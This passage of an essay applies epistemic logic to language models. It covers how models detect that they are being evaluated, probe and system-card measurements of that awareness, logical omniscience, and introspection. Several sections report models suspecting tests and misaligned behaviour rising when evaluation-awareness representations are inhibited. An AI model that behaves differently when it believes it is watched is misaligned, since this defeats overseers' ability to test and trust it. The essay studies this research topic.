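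One of their experiments suggests that the models' scores are far too high for ordinary use. Six models judged real coding sessions and gave an average score of about 0.5. Calibrated scores average to the base rate of evaluations, so if 99% of traffic consisted of real sessions like these, calibrated scores across all traffic would average 0.01. The questions may have caused part of the excess by raising the possibility of an evaluation.

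Rare events cause the same difficulty in other fields. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that automatic checks on an educational AI system produced 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures. After recalibration, there were 88 flags and 43 real failures.

### Does the model recognise the test or the format?

Benchmark questions usually look different from real requests, so a detector of *artificial* will often do well as a detector of *test*. To separate the two, researchers need material from w2 and w3, that is, real requests that look artificial and evaluations that look ordinary. Devbunova assembled both and applied probes to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. One probe learned only from w1 and w4, as is standard, and the other learned from all four kinds of prompt:

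| World | Prompts | Standard probe: "evaluation" | Probe trained on all four: "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| w2 | Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| w3 | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| w4 | Real requests as users wrote them | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. The other probe's success shows that the activations also contain information that separates w1 from w2. But all the w3 prompts came from one dataset, and another language model had rewritten the w2 prompts, so this probe may have learned to recognise where the prompts came from.

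Few users write multiple-choice questions, so a model that sees one has good reason to become more confident that it is being evaluated. It will be wrong at w2, but so would any agent that had only the format as evidence.

Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's four kinds of prompt to test models' answers. The best AUROC was 0.62, and Gemma-2 9B's fell from 0.68 on chat transcripts to 0.51, which is close to chance. They also reworded the oversight task from the Situational Awareness Dataset. One rewording reduced Gemma-2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, although a probe could still separate the two classes almost perfectly.

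Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewording disrupted the model's answers but not its internal representation. However, the reworded version also included a statement that the model was being tested. Accuracy rose by 5 points on the evaluation questions and fell by 52.5 points on the others, as we would expect if the model often believed this statement.

The style of the replies in a transcript also affects whether models take it for an evaluation. In EvalDetectBench, every model judged real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least like evaluations. When Li and colleagues kept only the user's first message and had each model write its own reply, the requests from those sessions looked the most like evaluations.

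### Internal signals and spontaneous remarks

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what a probe detects in a model's activations with what the model writes unprompted. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. To build the probe, they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. They used this direction to separate real user prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but below chance at some other layers.

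Each model also responded three times to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 (no sign that the model thought it was being tested) to 3 (the model adapted strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0. The correlation between the probe's score and this rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models, random directions reached a higher correlation than the probe.

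The correlation can't be very high when remarks are so rare. In the model that made the most, 6.1% of responses had a rating above 0. Even if the probe had ranked all of these above all the others, the rank correlation would have been only about 0.41, counting each response separately and treating all ratings above 0 as equal. For the model that made the fewest, with 0.17% of responses rated above 0, the maximum is about 0.07. Comparing the probe with random directions is more informative, because the same maximum applies to them.

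The probe's direction is still connected to the remarks. When Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations along this direction towards the evaluation side, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of the four models they tried.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe the testing of a new model, report a similar gap. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for individual turns in the behavioural tests:

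| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear cases, the model made a remark in only about 4% of the turns with internal signs, and researchers found internal signs in only about 27% of the turns with a remark. The two still coincided about four times as often as they would by chance.

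Later system cards mostly describe evaluation awareness in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness that had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as occurring at significant rates and "not always verbalized", and it reports significantly more remarks about being tested from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested.

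### Probes, answers and remarks as evidence of belief

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. How well a model's answers identified evaluations did not correlate significantly with how well a probe identified them from the model's activations. Results from one method therefore cannot be substituted for results from another.

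A probe can detect information that a model never mentions, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. When Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's representations of evaluation awareness, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The representations therefore seem to influence behaviour. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may consider whether a request is a test simply as part of recognising misuse, in which case it would also do so in real use.

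A probe's raw score is also not a probability, and a formula that converts it to one may work on one set of prompts but fail on another. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that the calibration of its probes for high-stakes conversations varied considerably between datasets.

A stated probability comes closest to b, since it is at least a number on the right scale. But asking for it may create the belief that researchers want to measure. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. A question that mentions evaluations could be a similar cue. Li and colleagues treat prompted answers as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that cannot recognise an evaluation when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. As they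 acknowledge, this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested in this setting.

Questions about a transcript also don't measure the self-locating part of the belief. A model may correctly judge that "the above conversation" was an evaluation without considering whether its own conversation is one. To measure P(*test*) as the model's own belief, researchers would have to ask during the conversation itself, and the question would then become part of the model's evidence.

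A spontaneous remark avoids this problem, because the model raises the possibility itself. However, "this may be a test" expresses only ¬K ¬*test*, which is true whenever the model cannot rule out an evaluation, even if it considers one very improbable. The absence of a remark is also weak evidence about what the model believes. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

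Changes in behaviour are also hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues added different statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had complied less only because they believed they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects.

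## What if a model does not believe what follows from its beliefs?

An agent modeled with the operator K knows everything that follows from what it knows. If φ is true at every accessible world, so is every consequence of φ, and the agent therefore knows those consequences too. This property, called logical omniscience, comes from the truth rule for K alone, so moving from S5 to KD45 or to a weaker system doesn't remove it.

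Probability has the same problem. Since P(φ) is the total weight of the worlds at which φ is true, equivalent claims must have the same probability, and every theorem has probability 1.

Suppose a language model's context contains a 600-digit number n. The model knows that n is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, but has no practical way to find them. Primes of this size end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often. Let *three* stand for "the smaller factor of n ends in 3". A model that cannot factor n can reasonably give *three* a probability of 1/4. But n has the same factors at every world where arithmetic holds, so *three* is either true at all of these worlds or false at all of them. The structure therefore gives *three* a probability of 1 or 0, and the model counts as knowing the answer.

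The problem can also affect the model's beliefs about its own situation. If the model knows that its conversation is an evaluation exactly when *three* is true, then *test* also has a probability of 1 or 0.

### Four ways to change the truth rule

Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to model agents that do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. They mention security as one field that needs such models, because researchers there usually assume that an adversary cannot factor large numbers.

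| Repair | The agent knows φ at w if | It can miss a conclusion that | The modeller must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sentences | φ is on the agent's list at w | is not on the list | where the list comes from |
| Awareness | φ is true at every accessible world and belongs to the agent's awareness set at w | is outside the awareness set | where the awareness set comes from |
| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to φ | the algorithm does not reach | which algorithm the agent uses |
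| Impossible worlds | φ is true at every accessible world, including impossible ones | is false at some accessible impossible world | which impossible worlds the agent considers |

A list can represent any state of knowledge, but only because the modeller has decided every case in advance. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) object that if any list is allowed, knowledge has no laws. An agent could know that Jones and Smith are both late without knowing that Jones is late. Restrictions on the lists would prevent this, but they seem arbitrary.

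*Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of being unaware of something, never having thought of it and being unable to compute whether it is true. For the first meaning, modellers usually choose a set of basic propositions and make the agent aware of exactly the formulas built from them. Someone who has never heard of quantum computers then doesn't know that they either are or aren't faster than ordinary computers. But a model that has just read a question about *three* is aware of *three* in this sense, so it still counts as knowing the answer. To avoid this, the modeller can leave *three* out of the awareness set because the model can't compute whether it is true. The model then doesn't know the answer, but it isn't uncertain in the usual sense either, because *three* has the same truth value at every world it considers possible.

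An algorithm for knowledge answers "Yes", "No" or "?". It is sound if it answers "Yes" only when φ is true at every accessible world, and "No" only when φ is false at one of them. An algorithm that searches for factors for a limited time would answer "?" to *three*. Halpern and Pucella also use the standard description of an eavesdropper, who can take messages apart and decrypt those she has the key for, but cannot break the encryption. Her algorithm tries to extract a message by these steps, and she knows that she has the message exactly when it succeeds. The drawback is that knowledge becomes relative to one procedure, so "knows that n is prime" means "knows by this particular test that n is prime".

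The last repair adds worlds that break the laws of logic or arithmetic. The modeller stipulates which formulas are true at an impossible world. For the number n there can be four worlds, one for each possible last digit of the smaller factor. Three of them are impossible, but the model can't identify which. If each world has a weight of 1/4, *three* has the probability that seemed reasonable, 1/4.

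It is harder to explain how the model can consider such a world at all. If it looked closely at a world with the wrong ending, it would find two factors whose product isn't n. Halpern and Pucella answer that agents describe worlds only roughly. The modeller starts with every combination of answers to the questions of interest, and a quick test removes the combinations that are clearly impossible. The test might establish that 3 is prime but not whether 2^24036583 − 1 is. With more computation, it can remove more combinations.

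### What probability changes

Without probability, the four repairs are equally expressive. For any finite set of formulas, each repair has a structure in which the agent knows exactly those formulas. For awareness, the proof uses an agent with no accessible worlds. Every formula is then trivially true at all accessible worlds, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. For impossible worlds, the proof needs only one accessible world, where exactly the chosen formulas are true. So no law of knowledge holds in general, not even factivity or introspection.

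This proof fails if at least one possible world must be accessible. Everything the agent knows is true at that world, so the agent cannot know both φ and ¬φ. If the actual world is always accessible, as in S5, factivity holds again. Halpern and Pucella prove that factivity is then the only law of knowledge that holds for either awareness or impossible worlds.

Probabilities require at least one accessible world, because the weights must be assigned to worlds. In an awareness structure all the weight is on possible worlds, so every law of probability holds. Two equivalent claims therefore have the same probability. The agent may not know this, but it can't know that their probabilities differ. An awareness structure can't represent partial confidence about the number n. A model that is 25% confident of *three* should have both K^0.25 *three* and K^0.75 ¬*three*, but in an awareness structure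 one of these is always false, because either *three* or ¬*three* has probability 0. The structure with four worlds allows both, provided the modeller stipulates that the two probability formulas are true at the impossible worlds.

With impossible worlds, the probability of a single claim only has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three accessible worlds: one with weight 0.4 where only φ is true, one with weight 0.4 where only ¬φ is true, and one with weight 0.2 where both are true. The weights add up to 1, but φ and ¬φ each have a probability of 0.6.

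The right repair depends on what P stands for. If it is an objective chance, equivalent claims should have equal probability and awareness is enough. If it is the agent's own degree of belief, Halpern and Pucella favour impossible worlds. The modeller can still keep the laws that the agent obeys. In Potash's tests, for example, the models' probabilities for a complete set of alternatives added up to almost exactly 1, although other laws failed. For such a model, the modeller would choose worlds that break the laws of arithmetic but treat "not" in the usual way.

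### Potential and actual knowledge

Wójcik (2025), in *From Potential to Actual Knowledge*, combines awareness with probability. K φ now means that the agent potentially knows φ, and A φ that it is aware of φ. Actual knowledge requires both:

E φ = A φ ∧ K φ.

An agent that actually knows φ and φ → ψ actually knows ψ only if it is aware of ψ. The probabilities come from giving all worlds equal weight and conditioning on the accessible ones.

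Wójcik's main aim is to exclude "improbable knowledge", which Timothy Williamson illustrated with an example like this. An agent can't rule out 100 worlds, including the actual one, and p is true at all of them, so the agent knows p. At each of the other 99 worlds, the agent also couldn't rule out a further world where p is false, so it wouldn't know p there. The probability that it knows p is therefore only 1/100. This example is possible only if accessibility is not transitive. Wójcik proves that if accessibility is reflexive and transitive, K φ is true exactly when P(K φ) = 1. The same holds for E if, whenever the agent is aware of something at one world, it is also aware of it at every world accessible from there.

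This logic can represent a model that has the information to answer a question but hasn't worked the answer out. It can't represent the model's 25% confidence in *three*, because it is built on awareness and P remains fully coherent. It also has no operation for reasoning. Wójcik's update deletes worlds that conflict with new information but leaves awareness as it was, whereas working out the factors of n would rule out no possible world but add a conclusion to what the model actually knows. As Wójcik acknowledges, a full logic of changing knowledge and probability for agents with limited reasoning is still an open problem.

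In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) allow an agent's awareness to grow. They point out that a mathematician who first hears of the Riemann hypothesis may change her beliefs without learning that any event occurred, so conditioning alone can't describe the change. But their theory is about gaining new concepts, and a model that can't factor n already has all the concepts it needs.

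### Knowledge in fragments

Hawke and colleagues criticise both parts of the division into actual and potential knowledge. Actual knowledge has more structure than an arbitrary awareness set, since anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late also knows that he is late. Potential knowledge may be unreachable. Suppose Beth knows Theorem 1 from her tutor and believes Theorem 2 because her usually reliable professor made a rare mistake. She then proves that the two theorems are inconsistent, so her potential knowledge now includes the falsity of Theorem 2. But if she reasons sensibly, she will begin to doubt her tutor and so lose her knowledge of Theorem 1 instead of learning that Theorem 2 is false. A language model that notices a conflict among its beliefs could likewise give up the true one.

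In their own theory an agent has several frames of mind, each with a set of worlds and a topic. The agent knows φ in a frame if φ is true at all the frame's worlds and its topic is part of the frame's topic. It knows φ if it knows φ in at least one frame. This accounts for two kinds of missed conclusion:

- William III may have known that England could avoid war with France, but not that it could avoid nuclear war with France, because nuclear war wasn't part of any topic he could think about.
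- Jones knows that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and he also knows that Boston lies further north. If he knows these facts in different frames, he may not realise that Mary has to travel north to visit Fred.

We can compare frames to the members of a group. Fagin and colleagues say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could deduce it by pooling what they know. Similarly, the knowledge that Mary must travel north is distributed across Jones's frames, though no single frame contains it.

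The number n is still a problem for this theory. Suppose the model knows, in one frame, that the smaller factor ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The topic of this claim includes the topic of *three*. If *three* is true, it is true at every world, so under the basic truth rule the model knows it in that frame. Hawke and colleagues deliberately set aside what an agent can compute, so this is a limit on the theory's scope rather than an error within it.

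### Prices for unproved claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) approaches the problem through probability alone, without worlds or accessibility in the basic picture. It describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities over time.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain logical induction by analogy with a stock market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner's probability for φ on day n is 25%, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ at 25 cents that day. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits over time by trading at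 the reasoner's prices.

If the reasoner priced both φ and ¬φ at 60 cents every day, a trader could make a guaranteed 20 cents a day forever by selling it one share of each. A logical inductor may make this mistake on some days, but it must eventually stop, so the trader's total profit is limited. De Finetti's condition is much stricter because it rules out even a single guaranteed loss, and a logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in the limit.

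In the slides for *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues use the claim that the tenth digit of √10 is 7 to show how thinking time changes probabilities. A reasonable probability might be 10% after a minute of thought, 1% after a day and 0% with unlimited time. By contrast, the probability of rolling a 7 on a ten-sided die stays at 10% however long one thinks.

Logical inductors learn patterns in which statements are true, often long before they could prove them, and use suitable statistics when the truth values look random, according to *Logical Induction*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of a talk on the theory. Given an endless series of numbers like n, a logical inductor could therefore settle on a probability near 1/4 for each claim like *three*, as long as no efficient method does better. But the guarantees concern the long run, so they don't fix its probability for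 any one number on a given day. The algorithm is also impractical. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the result, describes it as "computable (though inefficient)".

### Premises without conclusions

Language models miss conclusions that take only two steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the proportion of examples in which a model answers each step correctly on its own but gets the combined question wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues first described this gap for GPT-3 in 2022, and the 2025 paper confirmed it for newer models, including Llama 3.

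*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains of two facts, such as the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and the capital of that country:

| Model | First step | Second step | Combined, first wording | Combined, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

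A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, for example "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Some of these mistakes may come from misreading a nested question rather than failing to draw the conclusion. Wording matters, since Gemma got 11 chains right with each wording but got the same chain right with both wordings in only 9 cases. The sample is small, and models with one or two billion parameters are a poor guide to the largest current ones.

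Other experiments suggest that models can fail to combine facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" In most of its experiments, models rarely answered these questions correctly for a held-out group of people, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies of what happens inside models, which found that later layers often don't use the intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

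A model can also fail to infer what follows from facts in its prompt. In one task from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model reads the birth years of three people. It then reads, for each of three more people, which of the first three was born in the same year, and has to give the birth year of one of the second three. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had barely begun to learn this task. This result is for general-purpose pretraining, so further training in reasoning could change it.

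*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failures of this kind in up to 18% of cases in tests with questions and documents in several languages. If belief means giving the right answer, all these results violate the distribution law, because the model believes the premises but not what follows from them.

### Which repair fits a model that reasons step by step?

Fragmentation is a plausible explanation for the failures with facts learned in training, because a model may be able to retrieve those facts only in response to certain questions. It is a less natural explanation for the failure in the birth-year example, because all the premises are in one short prompt.

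Algorithmic knowledge covers both cases. A language model is an algorithm, though we have to specify how the question is worded, how tokens are chosen and how much reasoning is allowed. We can write K_t φ for "the model answers 'Yes' to φ after at most t tokens of reasoning". A model that has to answer immediately might fail to name the capital of Hamlet's country. If it first writes "Denmark", only a single-step question remains, and even the three small models always answered questions of that kind correctly. So K_t φ can be false for t = 0 and true for t = 20, although the model has received no new information.

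Like Berglund and colleagues' answer-based definition, this version of K is not factive. It also need not grow with t, because a longer chain of reasoning can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the program picks tokens at random, it can give different answers for the same t.

Impossible worlds are a better fit for degrees of belief. Before reasoning, the model gives weight to several worlds with different answers, only one of which is possible. It should shift weight towards that world as it reasons, but if it makes a mistake, it may rule out the possible world and keep an impossible one. Logical induction adds a long-run standard for how the probabilities should change, though a trained model may not meet it.

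Sometimes the details of the algorithm don't matter. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice, who wants to know whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message but doesn't care how. She can use awareness sets to model some worlds where the eavesdropper is aware of the message's contents and others where the eavesdropper isn't, and assign probabilities to both kinds of world. A researcher could use the same approach to represent her uncertainty about whether a model has worked out that it is in an evaluation.

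### The case for leaving S5 alone

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats logical omniscience as a question of how far to idealise an agent. S5 is a sensible choice if K stands for the information an agent holds, as it does in interpreted systems. Reasoning then makes no difference to what the model knows about the world. The tokens it writes depend only on its context, its parameters and perhaps some random choices, so the only further worlds they can rule out are those that differ in the random choices.

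Wójcik gives a good reason to keep this idealisation for some purposes, which is that if even a logically omniscient agent can't know something, no real agent can. So no amount of reasoning gives a model knowledge of *test* when the contexts at w1 and w2 are identical. The limit applies only to knowledge, since a model can still become convinced that it is being evaluated and happen to be right.

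S5 can also serve as a standard that models ought to meet. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a model that asserts something takes on "epistemic obligations", further claims that it cannot deny without incoherence. For example, a model that judges a proof to be wrong cannot coherently offer that proof when asked for a correct one, though it may offer a different one. On this reading, a model that misses a two-step conclusion has made a mistake, but it isn't a counterexample to the logic. The standard is controversial even for ideal agents. Hawke and colleagues report that epistemologists disagree about whether an ideal agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

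The choice matters in practice when a developer hides the signs of an evaluation behind a hard calculation. In the S5 sense, the model knows it is being tested even before it does the calculation. That is the right assumption for a developer who wants the evaluation to stay hidden however much the model reasons. To predict what the model will do with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the developer has to find out by experiment whether K_1000 *test* is true.

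## Can a model know what it knows, and reason about itself without paradox?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, and a logic of knowledge and belief ought to be able to describe this. S5 knowledge combined with KD45 belief cannot do so if confidence in φ includes believing that one knows φ. The difficulty comes from four principles:

- Negative introspection: ¬K φ → K ¬K φ.
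- Knowledge brings belief: K φ → B φ.
- Consistency: the agent never believes both φ and ¬φ.
- Conviction: B φ → B K φ. Whatever the agent believes, it believes that it knows.

Suppose a model is fully confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and let φ stand for this claim. Assume that the model doesn't know φ:

1. B φ, because the model believes φ.
2. B K φ, from line 1 by conviction.
3. ¬K φ, by assumption.
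4. K ¬K φ, from line 3 by negative introspection.
5. B ¬K φ, from line 4, because knowledge brings belief.
6. Lines 2 and 5 violate consistency, so the assumption in line 3 is false and the model knows φ.

Factivity then implies that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The same argument works for any φ, so belief and knowledge collapse into one another and no belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this result to Kraus and Lehmann (1986) and credits van der Hoek (1993) with showing that giving up any one of the four principles prevents the collapse.

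### Making room for confident error

Line 4 looks like the weak point, because a model that is confidently wrong about Sydney doesn't know φ and doesn't know that it doesn't know φ.

A structure without negative introspection can represent such a case. In the evaluation example, the model recognises a phrase found only in evaluation prompts but doesn't notice when the phrase is missing, so it knows *test* at w1 but can rule out neither world at w2. Suppose that at both worlds it believes it is at w1. At w2 it then believes *test*, which is false, and believes that it knows *test*, because it knows *test* at w1. Accessibility is still reflexive and transitive, so factivity and positive introspection hold, but it is not symmetric.

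The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built a system of this kind. It keeps conviction and both introspection principles for belief, in the strong form that an agent knows what it believes and what it doesn't believe. For knowledge it keeps only positive introspection. In this system an agent believes φ exactly when it doesn't know that it doesn't know φ:

B φ ↔ ¬K ¬K φ.

If an agent believes φ, it believes that it knows φ. Since its beliefs are consistent, it doesn't believe that it doesn't know φ, and therefore doesn't know that it doesn't know φ. Conversely, if an agent doesn't believe φ, it knows that it doesn't believe φ, and can conclude that it doesn't know φ. If we added negative introspection for knowledge, ¬K ¬K φ would be equivalent to K φ, and belief would again collapse into knowledge.

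Another option is to weaken conviction. Someone can believe that a train will be late without believing that she knows it, and a model that believes everything with a probability above 0.9 will have many such beliefs. Weakening conviction prevents the full collapse but doesn't help with the model that is wrong about Sydney. If that model also believes that it knows φ, line 2 holds without conviction, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

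*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that Stalnaker's principles seem plausible only because we switch between what an agent knows from the evidence it has and what it could come to know from evidence it could find. For example, a model might believe φ and believe that a search would confirm φ, without believing that it already has that confirmation. The paper therefore uses separate operators for knowledge and knowability, and defines belief in terms of both.

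Halpern's 1996 solution applies the principle that knowledge implies belief only to claims that contain no K or B. Line 5 applies the principle to ¬K φ, so the restriction blocks that step. The restriction suits language models if K stands for the information in the model's internal state. Negative introspection then holds automatically, even for a thermostat, but the model may have information about itself that never affects its beliefs. The model then "knows" that it doesn't know φ only in the sense that its state doesn't guarantee φ, and it can still firmly believe that it knows φ.

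### Margins for error

Positive introspection has critics too. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) describes someone looking from a distance at a clock with one hand and an unmarked face. She can see roughly where the hand points. Suppose the hand has 60 possible positions and is at 20, and she can locate it by sight to within 5 positions. Then she knows p, the claim that the hand is between 15 and 25.

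But for all she knows, the hand is at 25. If it were, she would know only that it is between 20 and 30, so she would not know p. She therefore knows p without knowing that she knows it. In the structure, position 25 is accessible from 20 and position 30 from 25, but 30 is not accessible from 20, so accessibility isn't transitive. A language model that can judge the number of items in a long list only to within five would likewise know some things without knowing that it knows them, if what it knows depends on the true number in this way.

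If all positions start out equally probable, conditioning on what she knows leaves 11 equally probable positions. She knows p at only one of them, 20, so the probability on her own evidence that she knows p is 1/11, or about 0.09. Williamson calls this improbable knowing. With a margin of h positions, the probability is 1/(2h + 1), which we can make as small as we like by dividing the dial more finely.

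She can even know that she probably doesn't know p. The probability that she knows p is at most 1/11 at every position on the dial, so she knows that it is this low, knows that she knows this, and so on.

The example also shows that K p can be true when K^b p is false. At 20 she knows p, and P(p) = 1. But she cannot rule out that the hand is at 25. If it were, she could not rule out positions 20 to 30, and only 6 of these 11 positions make p true. The same holds for 15. At 20 she therefore knows only that the probability of p is at least 6/11, so K p is true but K^0.6 p is false. This cannot happen in S5, where K p always implies K^1 p.

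The simple model unrealistically assumes that she knows exactly how good her eyesight is. Williamson gives a separate argument for the case where she doesn't. In possibilities where her margin is larger than it actually is, she doesn't know p. Where it is the same, the probability that she knows p is less than 1/2, as before. Where it is smaller, that probability is at most 1. So if larger and smaller margins are equally likely, the overall probability that she knows p is at most 1/2.

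### Does the clock refute positive introspection?

Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, reply that Williamson's clock model also sets excessively strict conditions for some kinds of knowledge about one's own knowledge. A person who sees that the hand is somewhere around 20 normally knows that she can't rule out 19 and that she can't rule out 20. In the model she can't know both, because for all she knows the hand is at 25, where she would rule out 19. By the same reasoning, the only position she can know that she hasn't ruled out is the actual one. Dutant and Rosenkranz find this implausible, which makes the model weak evidence against positive introspection.

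They show that uncertainty about the margin doesn't solve the problem, and propose margins that widen as the hand moves away from where it seems to be. If the hand is at 20, she knows it is between 15 and 25, but if it is at 25, she knows only that it is between 10 and 30. Now she can't rule out 19 at any position she considers possible, so she knows she can't rule it out.

This fixes the fault they identified, but positive introspection still fails. With these figures, she still knows p at 20 but would not know it at 25, and the probability that she knows p is still 1/11.

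A different reply concerns the source of the error. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that the argument needs non-standard assumptions about what looks like ordinary observational error. On the usual account of measurement, an observer gets a reading that may differ from the true value. Suppose the clock looks to her as if it points to 20, and such readings are never off by more than 5. She then knows p wherever the hand is between 15 and 25. If she also knows her reading exactly, the worlds she can't rule out are those with the same reading. "Has the same reading as" is an equivalence relation, so she knows that she knows p.

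Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on a fixed margin. ("KK" is another name for positive introspection.) Williamson supposes that the observer can't rule out a world where the whole situation, including the hand and any peculiarities of her eyesight, is rotated by a small angle. By symmetry, an observer in that world can't rule out a world rotated by the same angle again, and so on round the dial. If accessibility were transitive, the original observer couldn't rule out any of these worlds, and would know nothing about where the hand is. Since she does know something, accessibility isn't transitive.

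A defender of positive introspection can answer that the observer does rule out the rotated world, because her reading would be different there. The disagreement is then about whether an observer can always distinguish a reading of 20 from a reading of 21. A computer program that stores its reading as a number has exact information about that reading, so positive introspection holds for it when K means information held. Whether a language model can use such differences between its own internal states is an empirical question.

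### Living with improbable knowing

Wójcik accepts positive introspection partly because rejecting it has odd consequences. The observer gives p a probability of 1 and "I know p" a probability of 1/11, so she gives "p, but I don't know p" a probability of 10/11. If a probability above 0.9 justified belief, she would be justified in believing that odd sentence. Suppose also that an action is rational if and only if she knows p. She does know p, so the action is rational, although on her evidence it almost certainly isn't.

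Wójcik's remedy is to read K as potential knowledge. On this reading, an agent that has a procedure that would establish φ also potentially knows that it potentially knows φ. Transitivity is then a reasonable requirement, and it rules out improbable knowing. But Williamson argues that his examples also count against the weaker principle that anyone who knows φ is in a position to know that she knows it. The observer can't distinguish the relevant positions, so thinking longer would not help. Wójcik's reading is plausible when the obstacle is unfinished reasoning, as with a model that has not yet factored a number, but less plausible when it is poor resolution.

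Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, defend rival models in which agents know that they know and the odd sentences don't arise. They say Williamson sees no value in these models. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) starts from the worlds compatible with the agent's evidence, discards those that are sufficiently less normal than some other, and treats the rest as the agent's belief worlds. It then gives two definitions of accessibility for knowledge, a transitive one for followers of Stalnaker and another for followers of Williamson.

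### What models can report about themselves

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports an early Anthropic test in which models proposed an answer to a question and then gave the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The predictions were good on questions like those in training and partly carried over to new kinds of question, though with worse calibration. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source.

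P(IK) estimates how often the model's sampled answers would be right, so it counts lucky guesses as successes and can take any value between 0 and 1. P(K φ), by contrast, can only be 0 or 1 in S5.

A model can also predict itself well without introspection. For example, it may have learned that questions about obscure people are hard for everybody. To test for introspection, researchers need to check whether the model predicts itself better than an outsider with comparable information could.

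In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, for example a property of the answer it would give. As a control, they trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, even after further training had deliberately changed its behaviour. This worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

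Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models that had received no special training for the task. They asked each model about grammar and likely next words, and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to the text. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a very similar model's probabilities, but they did not. The two studies' results are compatible, since they used different tasks and only the first trained models to predict themselves.

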